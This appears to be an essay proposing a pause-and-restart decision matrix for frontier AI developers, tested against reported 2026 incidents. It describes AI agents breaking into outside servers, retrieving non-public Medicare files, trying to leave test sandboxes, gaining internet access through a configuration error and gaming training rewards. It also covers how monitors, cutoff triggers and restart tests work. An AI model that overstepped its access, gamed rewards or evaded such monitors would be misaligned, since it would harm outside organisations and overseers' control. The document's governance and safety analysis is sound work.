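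Anthropic replaced the pledge with two conditional ones for models past the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could end this delay with no improvement in safety. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Neither pledge covers a close race with a careless competitor. For cases outside the pledges, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" a pause, so the action column has no committed action for the situation the rewrite was meant to prepare for.

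## A draft AI matrix, tested against the pauses of 2026

The matrix below is an invented example for one frontier developer, and a real developer would have to replace every number. The first table lists what the developer needs to know before each of five decisions. The second lists who makes each decision and what happens next.

In the tables, a model's *task horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside expert who works inside a company with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

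| No. | Decision | Signs | Who measures | Developer's own conditions | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue or stop a frontier training run | Task horizon reaches 360 hours, if 1,000 would be dangerous; model cheats on training tasks | Evaluation team, every two weeks; embedded evaluator repeats the main tests | Security around the weights tested (must); monitoring covers the whole run (must); earlier copy of the model saved | Six weeks before the forecast date of danger |
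| 2 | Widen internal use with tool access | Agent tries to reach systems outside its task | Monitoring team, continuously; embedded evaluator samples the logs weekly | All use with tools monitored (must); shutdown tested this month (must) | Before access begins; 30 minutes after an alert |
| 3 | Release publicly | Tests can't rule out a dangerous ability; testers get past the safeguards; model oversteps its task | Evaluation team and outside testers, on the final version | Team on call to repair safeguards (must); access can be narrowed within an hour | Day before launch, with test results due two weeks earlier |
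| 4 | Restart after a pause | Outside testers look for the fault again and find nothing | Two outside teams, working separately | Cause known and repaired (must); same fault looked for elsewhere (must) | None; review every two weeks |
| 5 | Join a halt across developers at a government's request | Several developers report the same failure, or one reports a danger the others probably share | Government agency, from developers' reports and embedded evaluators | Legal authority to stop (must); lawful channel to other developers; shutdown tested | Time named in the request, or 72 hours |

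| No. | Trigger or decision | Who decides | Default | Actions | Who must be told | Restart condition | Expires | If rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | Chief executive to continue; chief executive or safety officer to stop | Stop | Save the model, halt the run, restrict access to the weights, move staff to repairs | Board the same day; government agency within three days | As in row 4 | At the next two-week test | Same standard; board may spend more on defense |
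| 2 | Decision to widen; trigger to cut off | Safety officer and head of security together to widen; anyone on duty to cut off; security team to clear an alert | No new access; cutoff if an alert is unresolved | Start with one team; after an alert, cut the tools, keep the logs, search other runs | Any outsider whose systems the agent entered, within 24 hours; board weekly | As in row 4 | After 30 days, or with a new model or tool | No change |
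| 3 | Decision | Chief executive; board's safety committee may refuse | No release | Vetted users first, others after four weeks | Government agency before launch; public at launch | Corrected model passes new tests | After 90 days, or with a major new tool | Same standard; defenders may get earlier access |
| 4 | Decision | Chief executive and board's safety committee together | Stay paused | Safety work first, then other work piece by piece; pause again after any new breach | Everyone who heard of the pause | Two clean tests after the repairs | After two weeks of limited running | A rival's progress doesn't replace a test |
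| 5 | Trigger if the order is binding; decision if it is voluntary | Board | 72-hour hold on the largest runs | Stop training above the named size; keep customer services and safety work going; admit inspectors | Agency; other developers through the agency; customers | Agency's published test, with one restart date for all | After 30 days unless the agency renews it | Report the refusal; board decides again after 30 days |

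### Giving agents tools and taking them away

Two people have to agree before an agent gets new tools, but anyone on duty can take the tools away. This is because a needless cutoff wastes some work, while access granted too early may let an agent change somebody else's computer, which the developer can't undo.

Suppose leaving a real breach running does 50 times as much harm as a needless cutoff. By the threshold formula used for the reserve company, the duty officer should cut off the tools once the chance of a real breach exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If one alert in 20 is real, the chance is 5%, so an alert that nobody can explain is enough to justify a cutoff.

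OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule works as a trigger, because if the teams can't settle the question in time, the pause follows without a further decision. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up the activity, so an agent could keep running for about an hour before the pause.

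Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a faster version built for the company's cyber evaluations. An automatic classifier blocks an agent's attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer needs this kind of trigger wherever serious harm could occur within an hour. It also interrupts legitimate work, and OpenAI warns Astra's users that its monitoring may sometimes stop long-running tasks by mistake.

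If only one alert in 20 is real, 19 cutoffs in 20 are needless, and people who see so many false alarms may start dismissing every alert. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some monitoring flags as false positives and left faulty training tasks in use too long. The draft therefore has the security team clear alerts, so that nobody clears an alert about their own work.

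### Restarting

The restart row has no latest time because a developer that stays paused can still restart next week, whereas the reserve company loses its southern option by waiting. But if rivals carry on and the best models' task horizon doubles every four months, the paused developer falls behind by about 4% in a week and 6% in 11 days.

The draft requires clean tests after the repairs. A list of completed repairs is weaker evidence, because a team that has just found several faults has reason to expect more. Suppose the staff puts the chance that a serious fault remains at 50%, and an outside team would find such a fault 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to 23%. If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it falls to 8%.

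Suppose that restarting with the fault does ten times as much harm as a needless extension of the pause. Restarting is then the better choice only if the chance of a fault is below 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Two clean tests bring the calculated chance down to 8%, just below that threshold, but one clean test is not enough. But two teams that use the same methods would tend to miss the same faults, so the real chance after two tests is probably higher.

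Anthropic used a fairly strict restart condition in the spring of 2026. In April it imposed a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its production *reinforcement learning environments*, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each of these needed repair and a new certificate before a training run could use it again. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet written criteria before returning to its old job.

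These conditions show that a company can write a restart rule in advance and apply it item by item. Anthropic concedes that some flawed environments still got past them, which is a good reason to restart in small pieces even after a clean test.

### How early to stop a training run

Suppose the task horizon of the best models doubles every four months, and a developer needs six weeks to test a model and decide what to do. Six weeks is 42 days and four months is about 122, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 27%, before the developer decides.

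Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The developer then has to start testing when the horizon reaches 1,000 ÷ 1.27, or about 790 hours. In other words, it needs a margin of about 21% below the danger level. Both inputs are uncertain, and the margin changes a lot with them:

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 weeks | Start testing at | Growth in 12 weeks | Start testing at |
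|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 61% | 620 hours | 160% | 380 hours |
| 4 months | 27% | 790 hours | 61% | 620 hours |
| 8 months | 13% | 890 hours | 27% | 790 hours |

The top row is plausible. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that speedup carried over to task horizons, a doubling time of four months would fall to two. A developer that planned with last year's trend would then be late, as a battalion would be if it planned for an enemy moving at 12 km/h and the enemy moved at 18.

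The calculation also assumes that somebody notices as soon as the horizon reaches the limit. If the evaluation team measures the horizon every two weeks, the model could pass the limit the day after a test, so the margin has to cover two more weeks of growth and the limit falls to about 730 hours. With a test every three months, it falls to 470.

The measurement itself may be the largest source of error, because a test can include only a few tasks that take a skilled person several months. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the limit falls from 730 hours to about 360, the figure in the training row. Even that figure assumes that danger begins at a horizon of 1,000 hours, and nobody has shown that it begins there or at any other horizon.

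A smooth curve also describes one company's models poorly, because they improve in jumps. A finished model doesn't get better while testers examine it, except through better tools and instructions. The 27% therefore matters most for a training run that continues during the tests. If the developer halts the run to wait for results, it needs a much smaller margin but has to pay for idle computers.

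Sometimes returning to an earlier copy of a model is better than continuing or stopping training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards in training. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. This is why the developer's own conditions include a saved copy.

### The July intrusion

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face caught the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face that same day whether the attack had affected it. OpenAI traced related activity in its own systems on July 19 and realized on July 20 that both companies were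 investigating the same incident.

Detection therefore took nine days from the start of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The agents had apparently been active on the open internet for several days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

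Soon after the discovery, OpenAI paused its frontier models' work in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this training pause on August 18, 29 days after the discovery, but the pause did not begin that day. OpenAI (2026) placed the review of the incident under its Safety and Security Committee but did not say in its announcements who ordered the pause.

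OpenAI checked whether each workload could safely resume, and gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure environments. The largest training run restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, while OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The internal-use row would have helped most, especially its requirement to monitor all internal use in which a model has tools. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. If monitoring had covered all such use and the monitors had recognized the behavior, an alert might have come within an hour. The release row would not have helped, because the harm happened during a test inside the company. A task horizon would not have helped either, because it measures what a model can do rather than what its agents are doing at a given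 time.

OpenAI decided much faster when it already had a test and a written threshold. In early August, it reached its "cannot rule out" judgment on Astra after a few days of evaluations, then tightened its monitoring. A capability test is an NAI with an observer already in place, whereas in July nobody was watching the right NAI.

### The Medicare notice

On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. Documents released to the Australian parliament in November allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* to reconstruct what followed:

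| Step | Date | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | June 18 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By August 12 | 55 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | September 10 | 84 |
| Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | Nine days after the email | 93 |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the agency. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The response was a notice rather than a pause, so there was nothing to restart. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organizations immediately and is reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits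 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

A 24-hour deadline for telling outsiders would have saved about 28 of the 84 days. Only earlier detection could have shortened the first 55. The training, release and restart rows wouldn't have helped.

The case also shows that a developer could meet the draft's 24-hour deadline and still leave the right people uninformed. OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day, and staff found it about 36 hours later. The cell should require a named contact and a confirmed reply.

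A notice written to such a short deadline may be wrong, or may reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI's reporting framework uses a "Slow Track" for publishing cases that affect a third party, for security reasons. This is a fair argument for delaying publication, but not for delaying a private notice to the agency that has to make the repair. The draft should set a separate deadline for each.

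### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic began reviewing records of its evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar.

That review began on July 23. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, but it does not give the exact date of the halt or name who made the decision. It also briefly halted its internal cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

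External evaluations resumed under conditions that another person could check. By default, testers should run them in an isolated environment without internet access and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for weaknesses in that environment under close human supervision. Each prompt should state the limits of the exercise, and a live monitor should end any run that exceeds them. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

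These incidents took place in an outside tester's environment, so the draft's internal-use row, read literally, would have excluded them. The row should cover all use before release, whoever runs the computers. With that correction, it would have been the most useful row here too. The release row would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests aimed at this behavior.

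Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. This is a critic's inference, but the timing supports it, since Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. Prompt incident reports between developers would be valuable even if no government asked for a halt.

### September's pause and after

On September 20, OpenAI paused the training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements. It lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

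OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents attack its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before the restart. OpenAI reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while evading its monitors. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI wanted to restart and was reporting on its own systems.

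On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified those patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The restart row would have made outside verification a condition of restarting. It would also have lengthened the pause, because two outside teams that each needed two weeks would still have been working on October 1.

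In the weeks before September 1, OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. The release row fits this case well. The sign came from OpenAI's own tests, so no outsider had to discover it, and the draft matrix would likewise hold the release until the model and its safeguards passed new tests. But the release row does not protect against risks from the model's use inside the company, so the internal-use row is still needed.

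No incident prompted Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The developer therefore delayed because of its own state of readiness, as a commander might hold back a unit that had run out of fuel. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

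The training row would have led to the same delay, because security around the weights is a must. The restart row would have added a test. UNN reports that Anthropic found and removed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how many remain.

A six-week delay leaves a developer about 21% behind rivals who carry on, according to the training-run calculation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledge slowing down has competitive disadvantages. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reports, which may suggest investors weren't alarmed, though one day's price can't show what they thought of the delay.

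### A halt across developers

OpenAI and Anthropic ordered all of these pauses themselves, so they provide no test of the row for a government request. The companies' statements indicate that such a request would need inspectors who could confirm that every developer had stopped, because that would remove part of OpenAI's uncertainty about its rivals' standards.

Competing companies that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggests limited exemptions for safety cooperation and warns that agreements with authoritarian governments have to account for secret violations. The draft handles the antitrust problem cautiously by letting developers communicate only through the agency, but it does not address secret violations.

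Amodei prefers checkpoints, at which a model that reaches a capability threshold must be shown to have specific safety properties before it can advance. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Checkpoints would probably handle foreseen dangers. The request row is for a failure that appears at several developers at once without crossing an agreed threshold.

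The draft's 30-day limit on such a halt is too short. If testing and deciding take six weeks, the halt would expire 12 days before they were finished. Sixty days would leave room for delay, and the agency could end the halt earlier if the tests went well.

### Correcting the rows in a tabletop exercise

A developer could find faults like these before an incident by running a *tabletop exercise*, in which people talk through a scenario in assigned roles. The roles here would include the chief executive, the safety officer, the heads of security and training, a lawyer, an embedded evaluator, a government official and a rival developer. Another player would control the model or a thief, within written limits. An adjudicator would decide what each action achieves, and a recorder would keep the log.

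The length of a turn has to suit the decision. An alert needs turns of an hour or less, while a restart needs turns of about two weeks. A group could cover both in a single exercise by playing the first night in short turns and then jumping ahead to the restart.

Suppose an alert reaches the duty engineer at 0300. The adjudicator knows that an agent has entered an outside organization's server, but the engineer sees only some unusual activity. At 0330 the alert is still unexplained, so the engineer cuts the tools. The lawyer then wants more facts before anyone tells the organization. Two weeks later, the head of training presents a list of repairs and asks to restart. The adjudicator has secretly decided that one fault remains, and rolls a ten-sided die for each outside team, which finds the fault on a roll of 1 to 7. The log might look like this:

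| Time | What the players did | Problem | Correction to the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0330 | Engineer cut the tools | Engineer didn't know who could clear the alert | Put the security team's number on the alert |
| 0500 | Lawyer delayed the notice to gather facts | Nothing said how little information was enough | Send the time and the affected system first, details later |
| 0900 | Safety officer wrote to a general mailbox | The official playing the agency never saw it | Named contact and confirmed reply |
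| Week 2 | Chief executive accepted one clean test | Fault remained, and the next turn brought another breach | Both tests complete before the vote |

The recorder should also write down when the sign appeared, when a player noticed it, and when and why someone made a decision. The group then replays the same night with a false alert. If the cutoff stops a month of valuable work, the players may decide that they underestimated the harm it would do.

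The adjudicator strongly influences what such an exercise appears to prove. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured part of that influence with an AI-refereed exercise about the July intrusion. Its seven roles are the laboratory, the investigators, the sceptics, the platform, the regulator, rival laboratories and the next generation of AI agents. The game has six turns, each representing a month. The roles disagree over what the investigators can prove about the agents' intentions. Each game uses one of three standards of evidence: the agents' recorded reasoning, their behavior alone, or recorded reasoning supported by another source.

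Epstein ran each standard with three sets of dice rolls, for nine games and 378 actions. A player states an action's chance of success, the adjudicator turns this into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed only how the adjudicator set the target. Running the same AI judge a second time changed 3 to 6% of outcomes when the judge could adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14 to 16% when it set the target alone.

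A panel of four AI judges differed from the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8. The panel must therefore have changed 24 outcomes in one direction and 16 in the other, and most of those changes would cancel out in the success rate. One of the exercise's published findings was based on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often that finding appeared.

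The experiment is good evidence that the method of ruling matters in this game. Epstein reported it in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and he belongs to the Long Game Project, which made the exercise. The players followed fixed scripts and couldn't react to a ruling, so the results don't show whether a regulator or a laboratory would decide well. Epstein also stresses that he measured how much rulings vary, not whether they are right.

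Epstein also reviews 2024 studies by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, which used AI systems as players and compared their choices with those of human experts, and a 2025 survey that Epstein helped to write. In the survey, 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and a proper debriefing are important, but they did not endorse realism as essential. A developer may therefore be able to learn something from a simple exercise with a few cards and a die.

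For the restart decision, a written rulebook that a human adjudicator can adjust after recording a reason is probably safest. If the rulebook seems doubtful, several people can write down the odds separately, reveal them together and use the median, a method Epstein takes from the wargame designer Mouat. Close agreement between their answers is only weak reassurance, because in Epstein's test the spread didn't show which rulings were fragile. Before changing a cell in the matrix, the group should replay the turn with another adjudicator to see whether the same cell fails again.
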